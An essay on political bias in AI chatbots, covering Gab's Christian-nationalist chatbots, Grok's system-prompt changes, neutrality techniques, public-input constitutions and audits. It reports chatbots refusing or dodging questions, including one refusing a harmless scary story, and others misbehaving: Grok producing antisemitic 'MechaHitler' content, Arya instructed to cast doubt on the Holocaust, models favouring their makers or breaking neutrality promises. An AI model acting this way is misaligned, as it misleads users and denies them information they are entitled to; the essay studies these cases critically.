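In *Building Based AI and Redefining the AI Landscape*, an episode of his podcast, Gab's founder, Torba, argues that AI is a machine that sorts data and that its results depend heavily on the biases of the people who feed it. Many left-wing critics of technology share this premise. Torba thinks the people feeding AI are mostly liberal, so he wants Christians to "counterbalance a largely liberal-driven AI narrative" by building "AI models that echo our beliefs", and he cites the First Amendment as giving them the right to do so. He denies that he wants to make AI religious and says that he wants a fair representation of values. In another episode,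 *Shaping the AI Narrative*, he opposes Silicon Valley's monopoly.

Torba also defends Gab's chatbots by pointing to the choice they give users. The New American's *How the Dissident Right Can Use AI for Good* quotes his plan for hundreds of chatbots, "each reflecting different biases and worldviews", and says users can pick from these or make their own. Gab built some left-leaning characters, including a Joe Biden chatbot. When WIRED asked about the chatbots, Torba replied that the platform is unbiased because it allows various views, including ones that dispute "mainstream narratives". He added that Gab had clearly "built something people want", according to the copy of his reply on downes.ca.

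The American Spectator's *Who's Teaching Those AI Machines Your Kids Will Learn From?* presents a more ambitious version, built around Brent Dusing, who founded a Christian gaming app. It argues that models must rest on the moral foundations of Western civilisation, including the common law and the Bible, because training inevitably reflects the worldview of whoever does it. This is nearly Hagendorff's argument with different values, since both treat one tradition's values as the common ground that any decent system needs.

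Grok's makers have offered more slogans than arguments for building in their politics. Dunivin and colleagues quote a leaked system prompt with the instruction to "avoid any answers that are woke", and they note that Musk opposes "wokeism" in the name of free speech. But instructing a model to avoid certain answers is an odd way to promote free speech, and the instruction rests on the assumption that woke answers are bad.

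Torba's premise about training text has some support, since Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every collection they sampled. His argument fails where he treats facts as worldviews, as in the instructions about the Holocaust that Gilbert reported. A Christian may want a chatbot that reasons from Christian ethics, but the number of people the Nazis murdered does not depend on anyone's values.

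Each of these arguments mixes claims that evidence could settle with claims that it couldn't:

| Argument | Evidence could settle | Evidence could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | Whether vaccines work, and whether training for truthfulness moves a model left | Who can suffer harm, and whether loyalty or tradition should count |
| Dunivin and colleagues | Whether ignoring a child's gender leads to missed diagnoses | How much stereotyping to accept in order to avoid a missed diagnosis |
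| Torba | Whether mainstream models lean liberal, and what happened in the Holocaust | Whether a chatbot should reason from Christian belief |

In every row, the conclusion that designers may build in their politics depends on the right-hand column.

### Swapping the politics

One way to test such an argument is to swap the politics and ask whether the people who made it would still accept the reasoning. Suppose a conservative company trains its model to be loyal, law-abiding and respectful of the sacred. The model leans right, and the company says that this is a predictable result of good training and that its critics are arguing against alignment. Hagendorff would surely object. He could say that avoiding harm is a universal value and loyalty isn't, but then he would need a definition of harm that conservatives could accept, and such a definition wouldn't produce the left-wing slant.

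Dunivin and colleagues do better, at least in principle, because they list a conservative stance among the options open to designers. They are much less accepting of an actual example, Grok, which produced antisemitic and misogynistic content and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after an update meant to make it less politically correct. They describe this as "socially regressive" and as the product of values that "license cruelty and domination". Most conservatives would condemn it too, so the case is little evidence of whether Dunivin and colleagues would tolerate a conservative system. A better test would be a chatbot that calmly favours deporting dual citizens who commit crimes. If they objected to this too, the objection would have to come from their own moral views, because the claim that designers must pick a stance permits such a chatbot.

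Torba's appeal to choice conflicts with his complaint about liberal chatbots. If a slanted chatbot is fine as long as users can choose another, then a liberal ChatGPT is fine too. He can answer that a few large companies leave people with little choice. That complaint is reasonable, but it is about market power, and breaking up those companies would resolve it without anyone building a Christian chatbot.

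Critics face the same test. The New Republic attacks George AI, a chatbot from the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as an example of tools "deliberately calibrated to reflect a specific political worldview while claiming to be neutral". It is unclear whether the magazine would say the same about a mainstream product. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question in a Washington Post test, although OpenAI promises neutrality. The word "deliberately" may not apply here, because no one has shown that OpenAI intended this, but the intention makes little difference to a user who gets a one-sided answer.

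Some people reject chatbots built for their own side. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri, writing as a Christian for Christians, rejects chatbots that confirm their users' views, whether liberal or conservative, and asks for tools that help people find out when they are wrong.

The test identifies people who apply a rule only to their opponents, but it can't show that both sides are equally right. Someone can fairly treat two cases differently after pointing to a difference that the other side could check, such as the historical record of the Holocaust. Claiming "my values are better" isn't enough, since anyone can say it.

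### Reach and mandate

The first argument against designers building in their politics is that an AI system can influence a great many people. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects AI to become the main way people learn about the world, including politics, and cites research suggesting that it already influences them. Torba seems to agree that AI has this influence. The Antisemitism Research Center, a critic of Gab, quotes him as writing that "the vast majority of people believe whatever the AI model tells them".

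Very few people are needed to build a political view into an AI system. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI essentially confirmed that someone had changed the system prompt to tell Grok to take the narrative seriously. A newspaper owner who wanted to promote the same narrative would have to get it past reporters and editors, some of whom would probably resign or talk.

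One argument for letting designers build in their politics is that we let newspapers have theirs. The comparison works quite well for Arya, a fringe product that people mostly seek out because of its politics. It works less well for a general assistant that people open to fix a spreadsheet and later ask about abortion, because they didn't choose it for its politics and may not notice that it has any. A newspaper also prints the same article for everyone, so its opponents can read and answer it, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and vary from one user to the next.

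The objection from reach therefore applies in degrees. It is weak against a small chatbot with a clear label and strong against one with hundreds of millions of users. (Whether a label can also show how a system behaves is a separate matter.)

Designers also have no mandate to settle disputes about abortion or immigration. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which the options matter about equally but differ in kind, so that neither is better and no common scale can rank them. Chang had a single person in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups, where the options affect different people, who have unequal power and disagree about how to compare them. A more careful calculation can't resolve such a choice, so they want developers to identify these choices early and give the people affected a way to object, rather than decide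 on everyone else's behalf. They argue that dissent is how people in a democracy report that a rule needs changing.

One reply is Torba's appeal to the First Amendment, which may well protect Gab from the American government. But people can have a legal right to do something wrong, and Torba himself thinks that liberal companies are misusing the same freedom.

A better reply is that nobody voted for even-handedness either. Anthropic chose it, just as Gab chose Christian nationalism. If the lack of a mandate rules out one default, it seems to rule out all of them, and a chatbot has to have some default. So the objection can't be a reason against every political decision designers make. It can still be a reason to prefer defaults that people on different sides would have some reason to accept, and defaults that they can get changed.

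Unlike AI designers, an elected government has a mandate of a sort, but its rules can still be disputed. In July 2025 the Trump administration barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Dunivin and colleagues object that the standards for political bias are contestable, so the policy lets the state discipline developers whose politics it dislikes. Their worry is reasonable, and it means that people who criticise designers for lacking a mandate may also object when an elected government intervenes.

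### Reasonable disagreement

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives the deepest version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, and that it would be a mistake to look for the true moral theory and program it in.

Gabriel's reasoning draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in free societies will always reach different views about how to live, even when they think carefully and in good faith. So even if a designer had found the moral truth, evidence and argument would probably not persuade everyone else of it. Building the system around that truth would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel warns that with a powerful technology, this could become a form of domination.

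He proposes starting from the idea that people are free and equal and asking what principles they could all accept for this one purpose. They needn't accept them for the same reasons. One person may support human rights because life is sacred and another because rights reduce suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Whether human rights or anything else can fill that role for AI is a separate question, but the idea already counts against designers who rely on premises that only their own side accepts.

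One serious difficulty with this is that Rawls was writing about the state, which, unlike a chatbot, can put people in prison. Gabriel acknowledges that the theory was made for the state. How well it transfers depends on how easily people can avoid the system. People can easily ignore Arya, but the comparison with the state becomes more plausible when someone's employer, school and doctor all use the same model.

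The other difficulty is that someone has to decide whose disagreement counts as "reasonable". Gabriel raises this problem when he asks whether a system that learns from human behaviour should leave out fundamentalists. Torba could say that a theory which begins with free and equal individuals has already sided with liberals. That objection is partly right, because fair principles aren't neutral between every view of the world, and a person who rejects equal citizenship will find them partisan. But most conservatives and most progressives accept equal citizenship even though they disagree about abortion, so principles that start from equality are still much less partisan than either party's programme.

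### "But our values are correct"

Designers with strong convictions may find all this irrelevant. Those who believe abortion is killing may object to a chatbot that treats killing as a matter for polite debate, while those who believe it is a basic right may object that the same chatbot treats women's freedom as an open question. A chatbot in 1850 would have been wrong to give balanced answers about slavery, however many people disagreed about it. Hagendorff similarly argues that genuine neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm.

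The reply usually assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers disagree about realism, but if it is correct, one side of the abortion debate may simply be mistaken, and disagreement doesn't make the views equally good. If we knew the answer to a moral question, balance on it would have no value of its own.

Moral realism doesn't settle which side is mistaken. A devout Christian and a secular human-rights lawyer can both be realists, each certain that the other is wrong. If anything, realism should make designers more cautious, because it means that they could be wrong too. Gabriel points out that in practice designers can only align an AI system with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself. He also doubts that any existing moral theory is the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either has strongly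 counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undecided.

A more modest designer might assign probabilities to several moral theories and have the system weigh them, an approach some philosophers call the parliamentary model. Gabriel replies that other people will assign different probabilities, so the designer would still have to persuade them. He leaves open whether advanced AI might one day help with moral philosophy, for instance by finding common ground between ethical systems, but even then people would need reasons to trust the results.

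Being right about politics also doesn't give designers the authority to build their views into an AI system. A doctor may know which treatment is best and still need the patient's consent. Consent isn't always required, since we enforce the law against murder without asking murderers to agree to it. But we leave making and enforcing that law to legislatures, which people can vote out, and courts, whose rulings they can appeal, rather than to a company that is confident it is right.

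Rejecting moral realism doesn't justify designers in building in their own values either. If there are no moral truths, those values aren't correct in the sense the designers need. Rejecting realism also doesn't prove that systems should be even-handed, since that is a moral claim too. Gabriel concludes that the debate over realism matters less here than it first appears. A community's shared moral beliefs help its members cooperate whether or not they describe an independent moral reality, and that is a reason to respect those beliefs.

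A company that believes it is right about abortion can say so in its own name. It can also sell a clearly labelled chatbot to people who want one that agrees with them, provided the chatbot gets the facts right. It has a much weaker claim to build the same view into a general-purpose assistant. Slavery is different, because almost nobody today would defend it on grounds that others could accept, and designers of any system may reasonably refuse to present it as an open question. But committed campaigners on both sides put abortion in the same category as slavery, so designers can't tell from the strength of their own convictions which disputes are settled.

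## If not the designers' values, then whose?

Designers who set their own politics aside still have to train a chatbot to say something about abortion. They could try to favour no side, follow each user's values, ask the public, or let people choose among systems with different declared politics. Each option takes some power away from designers but still leaves them with political decisions to make.

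### Favouring no side

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why strict neutrality is impossible. A moderate position is still a political one, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. In practice, a model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer in a particular conversation.

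Their case for approximating neutrality anyway rests on an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight techniques for getting closer to it, which would treat the abortion question quite differently:

| Level | Technique | What happens with the abortion question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | People may miss information they need, such as their legal rights |
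| One answer | Avoidance | It explains what a trimester is instead | The answer may confuse or frustrate the user |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant is still there |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | The shared answer may be slanted, and nobody gets a personal one |
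| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | It adopts the user's own slant | Users may hear only what they already believe |
| Whole system | System transparency | The maker publishes the system's known leanings | Users may be influenced anyway |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different chatbots take different sides | Users may be confused, and some systems may spread falsehoods |

A designer can't use all of these at once, since a chatbot that mirrors each user can't also give everyone the same answer. The two transparency techniques warn people about slant without reducing it. Choosing among the eight is therefore a political decision. For example, someone content with the current abortion law has less to lose from a chatbot that refuses to discuss it than someone who wants to change it.

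The main objection to balance is that it can make settled questions look open. Free Systems recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. Fisher and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought a chatbot should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, responded to 69 percent with a range of viewpoints and avoided another 17 percent. GPT-4o answered 65 percent directly.

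Designers who reserve balance for questions that are really in dispute have to say which questions those are. That is difficult even for a right that seems settled, such as the right to life affirmed in the Declaration, because people disagree about whether it covers a fetus.

### An answer that both sides call fair

Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a way to measure balance. He rejects the simpler idea of training a chatbot never to change anyone's political views, because such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody.

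His own rule is called maximum equal approval. Researchers show a draft answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others, not whether they agree with it or would have preferred a different one. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate among those that each side approves at the same rate.

Suppose that researchers test three drafts on whether the law should allow abortion after twelve weeks. These figures are invented:

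| Draft | Approval among supporters of legal abortion | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A: stresses women's autonomy and gives the other side a sentence | 90% | 40% |
| B: gives each side's best case at equal length | 60% | 60% |
| C: calls it a difficult question and stops | 25% | 25% |

The rule selects draft B. Draft A has the highest average, 65 percent, but only because it pleases one side. Draft C treats the sides equally, but it satisfies neither.

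Real results will rarely be exactly equal. A fourth draft might score 70 percent with supporters and 62 percent with opponents, which is less equal than draft B but better for both sides. Stray asks for equal percentages in one place and, in another, for the highest approval that all sides can reach together. The second version seems better, because the first would favor draft B even though both sides like it less.

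Stray bases the rule on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not on an assumption that the two sides have equally good arguments. He models it on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in a way that all the major participants can accept. He also expects it to reward accuracy, since people who care about evidence won't approve of an answer that leaves out theirs.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 7,434 participants and 208,152 evaluations of AI answers. On each of 20 issues, at least one answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. That is encouraging, because Stray had earlier guessed that the best possible answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval from each side. A chatbot won't necessarily produce such answers by itself, but designers could train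 a model to predict each side's approval and use its predictions to steer the chatbot.

The designers still have the power to decide who counts as a side. Suppose that a quarter of the opponents in the example would ban abortion without exceptions, and that only 24 percent of them approve of draft B, compared with 72 percent of the other opponents, which averages to the 60 percent in the table. If the designers count the strictest opponents as a separate side, the lowest approval for draft B falls to 24 percent. If draft C gets 25 percent from every group, and draft A gets less than that from the strictest opponents, then draft C, which says almost nothing, becomes the best draft even though nobody's opinion has changed.

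Stray calls choosing which positions to include perhaps the hardest part of his proposal. He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. He would also let the list depend on context. Someone who believes the earth is flat might see the best arguments for that view alongside the case against it, while other users would just be told that the earth is round. He warns that activists could manipulate the list by making a fringe view look popular.

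### The user's values

A chatbot could instead reflect its user's values. One version of this is called steerable pluralism, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes as letting people steer a model towards a particular perspective. The user might choose a setting or write instructions, or the chatbot might infer the user's politics from the conversation. This needn't take much computing power. Fisher and colleagues suggest giving each user a personal system prompt, or retraining only a small fraction of the model's weights.

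Having an AI system follow each user's values is attractive because its designers no longer impose one outlook on everybody. A Catholic who asks how to think about abortion could get an answer that draws on Catholic teaching, and a secular feminist could get one that starts from bodily autonomy.

Users may also notice problems that designers can't foresee. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when an AI research assistant behaved in a way that didn't fit the situation. The researchers mostly described unexpected responses and failed tasks, not violations of abstract principles, and they often couldn't say which of their values was at risk until they had discussed the episode. They imagined using maps and sliders to adjust the system, and some thought the right response was to stop using it. A study of 12 academics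 and their research tools can't show how people would handle abortion, but it suggests that a list of values chosen in advance will miss things that matter to people.

The obvious danger is sycophancy. Companies could have a commercial reason to allow it, since people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, as Fisher and colleagues note.

People don't always prefer answers that agree with them. Free Systems reports a survey in which a representative sample of Americans rated AI answers to contentious political questions. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party more highly than the other party did, but both groups, along with independents, gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. According to Harrison (2025), a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. People may value neutrality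 more in a survey than when they are arguing with a chatbot, so these findings don't rule out demand for chatbots that flatter users' political views.

A defender of user values can also distinguish tailoring from flattery. A chatbot can reason from someone's religious beliefs and still state the medical facts correctly and explain opposing views. Tailoring is easier to trust when the user has openly chosen the perspective. When the system guesses the user's perspective, it may accommodate some people more than others, as GPT did with liberals in Timoneda's conversations about abortion.

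Even if users could choose an AI system's values, its designers would still set the default for people who express no preference, and they would still limit the choices. They might let a user ask for a Catholic or a libertarian perspective but not a Nazi one, and they would have to decide whether to allow a conspiracy theorist's. User control also doesn't help much when the answer is for somebody else. If a campaigner asks for a thousand messages aimed at wavering voters, following the campaigner's values affects a thousand people who didn't choose those values.

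### The public's values

In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) argues that small groups of similar people now decide in private how AI systems behave. The alternative is to ask the public, which researchers have tried.

In the best-documented exercise, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

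To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it, which protects a minority from being outvoted. If 90 percent of both groups agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 98 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agree, it scores only 0.59, even though most people in both groups support it. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each.

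The researchers turned the surviving statements into a constitution of 75 principles. They then trained two versions of an early Claude model in the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's put more stress on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at mathematics and language. When asked whether climate change is real, both models declined to judge, but the public's model also reported the overwhelming scientific consensus. The change had odd effects too. Participants had approved a principle against scary answers, and the public's model refused a user's request for a scary story about death.

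The public's model did not lean measurably more liberal or conservative than the other model. But it was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, which the researchers attribute to its refusing political questions more often.

One would expect this from the filter. Participants proposed both that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups, so the researchers dropped both. A statement for or against abortion would almost certainly have failed too. An instruction to be as unbiased as possible on every topic did pass, which returns designers to the problem of neutrality. Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but the agreement may partly reflect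 how general the statements were.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make a similar complaint about vague principles and offer a different method. They presented 500 Americans with specific, divisive situations, including one in which a Christian girl asks a chatbot for advice about having an abortion. An AI interviewer helped participants work out what a good response should attend to, such as whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, or help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then judged which value in a pair was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these comparisons into a "moral graph".

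About 89 percent of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion tended to rise in the graph, although nobody had labeled them experts. But the researchers didn't train a model on the graph. They had also decided at the start to collect ways of helping the girl rather than ideological commitments such as "pro-life". Someone who believes that abortion is killing may think this leaves out the most important thing. A chatbot could also follow both criteria with the girl and still lack guidance on what to say about the law.

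OpenAI has since applied public input to the rules for its own products. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers, some using AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals.

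According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI rejected some changes that participants favoured, including allowing more tailored political content. OpenAI says its reviewers considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, a risk that participants couldn't see when ranking individual answers. That is a sensible reason, but OpenAI still had the final say and didn't go back to participants to check the changes it made. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises public-input projects in general because people supply their views but have no power over the final model.

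Some newer work tries to let the public contribute more. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf, in this case about how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. The 746 participants tried three processes: having these agents represent them, joining a discussion themselves, and giving input to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. The agents came second, closing 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

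In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents had more influence over the outcome when they were told to write at greater length or be less cooperative. Agents built on Claude also had more influence than those built on four rival models. In a real public process, people who were good at instructing an agent could therefore have more say than their neighbours. The human participants deliberated with AI stand-ins and not with one another, so the study can't show whether real opponents would accept the result.

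Using public input requires deciding which public to ask. Huang and colleagues consulted only Americans, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a broader exercise, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States gave their opinions on chatbots before and after deliberating. Majorities in Brazil and Germany may want different things, and someone has to decide whether each country gets its own chatbot. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a study of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that human preferences varied much more than the tested models' responses.

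Whichever public the designers choose to represent, some of its members will have their values overruled. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that publishing a constitution makes a model's values easier to debate, but that the model still applies them to users who disagree. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement. Under this scheme, a constitution could condemn slavery as a settled matter and list abortion as contested. This is more honest than pretending there is a consensus, but people would then argue about which label each provision should get.

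### A choice of openly political systems

Designers could also stop looking for values that everyone can share. At a Hoover Institution meeting in March 2025, several participants expected a marketplace of models with different political values. Researchers would measure each model's slant, and companies would show users a menu. Participants acknowledged the risk of echo chambers but thought a marketplace preferable to a few companies imposing their beliefs on everybody. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh added that an American law requiring neutral AI would probably violate the First Amendment.

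Partisan chatbots would have a precedent in newspapers. Free Systems notes that in 1870 almost 90 percent of the urban American dailies that covered politics advertised their link to a party. In the twentieth century, newspapers began to compete on neutral facts as well. On a hopeful view, rival chatbots would do the same, because a conservative chatbot that got its facts wrong would lose users to a more accurate conservative one. But cable news, talk radio and the internet later brought partisan media back, and social networks now have their own political audiences.

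The main worry is that people on different sides would stop encountering the same facts and arguments. Stray thinks designers can do better than sending citizens into "congenial filter bubbles". He also doubts that a political label gives a chatbot enough guidance. He cites research in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Labeling a chatbot "conservative" or "progressive" doesn't settle that question. A popular chatbot will be asked about thousands of disputes that its makers never considered, and it needs a sensible default for them whatever its declared politics.

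A market would also need buyers who know what they are choosing. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings on, for example, economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries. They caution that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias. In an experiment that Fisher presented at the Hoover Institution, slanted models changed the minds of some of the 300 Democrats and Republicans who took part, though those who knew more about language models seemed to be swayed less. Labels and education might therefore help people without fully protecting them.

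The openly partisan chatbots so far are mostly conservative, so people who want one that is openly socialist, or Christian but not nationalist, have few established products to choose from. Training a competitive model costs more than most political movements can afford. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper, but then the movement depends on a company whose politics it may dislike.

Whoever runs the menu would have a lot of political power too. They would decide where the centre lies, which leanings to measure and which chatbot comes installed on a new phone. They would also have to decide whether to list Gab's Arya, with its instructions to cast doubt on the Holocaust, as a conservative option. Many conservatives would be appalled to see it representing them, while Gab would presumably call it censorship to leave Arya out.

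## What does a declaration of politics prove?

If people could choose among openly political chatbots, the chatbots would need labels, and the companies selling them would write many of those labels. A company that calls its chatbot "progressive" or "neutral" tells people what it intends, or at least what it wants them to believe it intends. That is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer a question about abortion.

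In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that people often confuse: the outlook of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour the model actually produces. A developer who writes "I am a socialist" has declared an outlook, and a company that publishes rules for its chatbot has declared an intention, but finding out how the model behaves requires examining its answers.

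### What a declaration is good for

An audit, meaning a systematic test of how a system behaves, cannot cover every topic, so a declaration can help an auditor decide where to look. If the team behind a chatbot says that it supports abortion rights, a sceptic can start with abortion and can also check whether the team's own test questions favour its side. But people choose what to declare, and they may leave out what matters most. Finke and Casper, for example, found that some models are lenient towards their own makers, an interest that no company had announced.

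People can also hold a company to its declaration. GPT's slight lean towards legal abortion counts against OpenAI because the company had promised neutrality, whereas the same answers from a chatbot sold as pro-choice would break no promise.

Specific declarations are the most useful because they can be tested. Anthropic promises that Claude won't take sides on abortion, but in tests with strongly conservative users it often did. It is much harder to say which answers would break Gab's promise to build AI tools "for the glory of God".

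A company whose AI reflects the values it declared still hasn't shown that those values are right. An opponent of abortion will object to a pro-choice chatbot even if its maker labelled it honestly.

### The difference in numbers

A declaration of politics can't help anyone tell slanted chatbots from unslanted ones if the teams behind both make it equally often. If 100 of 200 chatbots have a political slant, one picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being slanted. If 60 of the slanted chatbots and 60 of the unslanted ones come from teams that declare their politics, then 60 of the 120 chatbots with a declaration are slanted, so the chance is still 50 percent. It would also be 50 percent if five teams of each kind had declared their politics, or 95.

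An audit can help, even if it makes mistakes. Suppose that it flags 80 percent of slanted chatbots and wrongly flags 10 percent of unslanted ones:

| What someone learns about a chatbot | Slanted chatbots this is true of | Unslanted chatbots this is true of | Chance that the chatbot is slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its team declared its politics | 60 | 60 | 60 ÷ 120 = 50% |
| The audit flagged it | 80 | 10 | 80 ÷ 90 = 89% |
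| The audit passed it | 20 | 90 | 20 ÷ 110 = 18% |

Multiplying odds gives the same figures. The starting odds of slant are 1 to 1. A slanted chatbot is eight times as likely as an unslanted one to get a flag, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. A declaration leaves the odds unchanged because it is equally likely whether or not the chatbot is slanted.

Slanted and unslanted teams may not declare their politics equally often. Gab announced a conservative aim and did move its chatbot to the right, so a declaration is probably some evidence of slant. As an invented example, if half of all teams were slanted, and 60 percent of slanted teams but only 30 percent of unslanted teams declared their politics, a declaration would raise the chance of slant from 50 to 67 percent. Anyone who wants to treat declarations as evidence first needs the real rates, and finding them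 would require auditing many chatbots from both kinds of team.

The same reasoning applies to promises of neutrality. If nearly every large company says its chatbot is neutral, whether or not it is, the promise is very weak evidence that any particular chatbot is neutral.

An audit can also change the views of people who start out far apart. Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure that a chatbot is slanted, and a supporter puts the chance at 10 percent. If the audit flags the chatbot, the critic should be 99 percent sure and the supporter 47 percent. If the chatbot passes, the figures should fall to 67 percent and 2 percent. They still disagree, but either result moves both of them in the same direction. This works only if both accept the audit's error rates, so they need to agree on how to run it before they see the result.

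Choosing those error rates takes a value judgement too. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument about "inductive risk". Researchers who might be wrong have to decide which mistake would be worse, and they can't settle that from the evidence. Suppose the auditors lower the threshold for flagging a chatbot, so that the audit catches 95 percent of slanted chatbots but also flags 40 percent of unslanted ones. A pass is now more reassuring, since it leaves only an 8 percent chance of slant, but a flag is weaker evidence, since the chance of slant is then 70 percent. Someone worried about hidden propaganda may prefer this version, while a company that could lose a contract over a false flag will prefer the original.

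Dung adds that many findings about AI alignment are "mixed claims", empirical claims that define one of their terms through a value judgement. "This training made the model less harmful" is an example, because it depends on what counts as harm. Researchers could present such results as conditional on a definition, but Dung finds that they usually don't. No abstract in the experimental studies he reviews identifies an assumption as ethical. He wants researchers to be open about their values and wants people inside and outside the field, including the public, to scrutinise the work.

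Researchers' definitions can be more useful to declare than their political identities, such as "we are feminists", because an opponent can test how a definition affects the result. If researchers write "we counted an answer as harmful if it discouraged a legal abortion", an opponent can change the definition, score the answers again and see whether the result changes.

### The dispute over positionality statements

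Academics who declare their outlook usually make the more personal kind of statement. *Positionality and Its Problems* (Savolainen et al., 2023) accepts that such statements address real concerns about the limits of knowledge but gives three reasons to avoid them.

Their first reason is that nobody can write a credible declaration, because the outlook that distorts a person's research also distorts the person's account of that outlook. A progressive researcher may sincerely report a commitment to equality and never notice an assumption that all her colleagues share. This is a good argument against treating a declaration as a full account of someone's biases. It is weaker against a modest declaration such as "I have campaigned for abortion rights", which can be true and relevant even if the researcher has blind spots.

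They also argue that the statements are unnecessary, because science reduces bias by having researchers check each other's work, and the biographies of individual scholars don't matter to that process. The numerical example supports them, since only the audit is useful there. But this process needs people who are motivated to find mistakes. If almost everyone in a field has the same politics, an error that suits those politics could survive for a long time. Declarations could at least show that nobody with opposing politics had checked the work.

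Finally, Savolainen and colleagues say that asking scholars to disclose information about themselves undermines the norms that keep research impartial. Anonymous peer review is one such norm. A reviewer who learns that an author is a conservative Christian may judge that author's paper on abortion differently, whatever its methods. They would rather protect scholars' freedom to bring different views to research, and insist that everyone be open and rigorous about methods.

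In *Positionality statements in science*, Karhulahti (2024) thinks that such statements can be useful for various research designs across the sciences when researchers use them knowingly, and he wants to help researchers work out whether one would contribute to their own study. On that view, a statement's usefulness should depend on the study. A researcher who interviews women about their abortions may get different answers depending on who they think she is, so her identity is part of how she collected the data. A researcher who sends a fixed list of questions to a chatbot has much less reason to describe herself, although her politics may have influenced which questions she chose.

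These two positions are closer than they look, since Savolainen and colleagues object to a general push for statements and Karhulahti doesn't say that every paper needs one. But they disagree about whether a well-made statement is worth having at all. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (*Theory & Psychology*, 2026) has since criticized the assumptions behind the practice.

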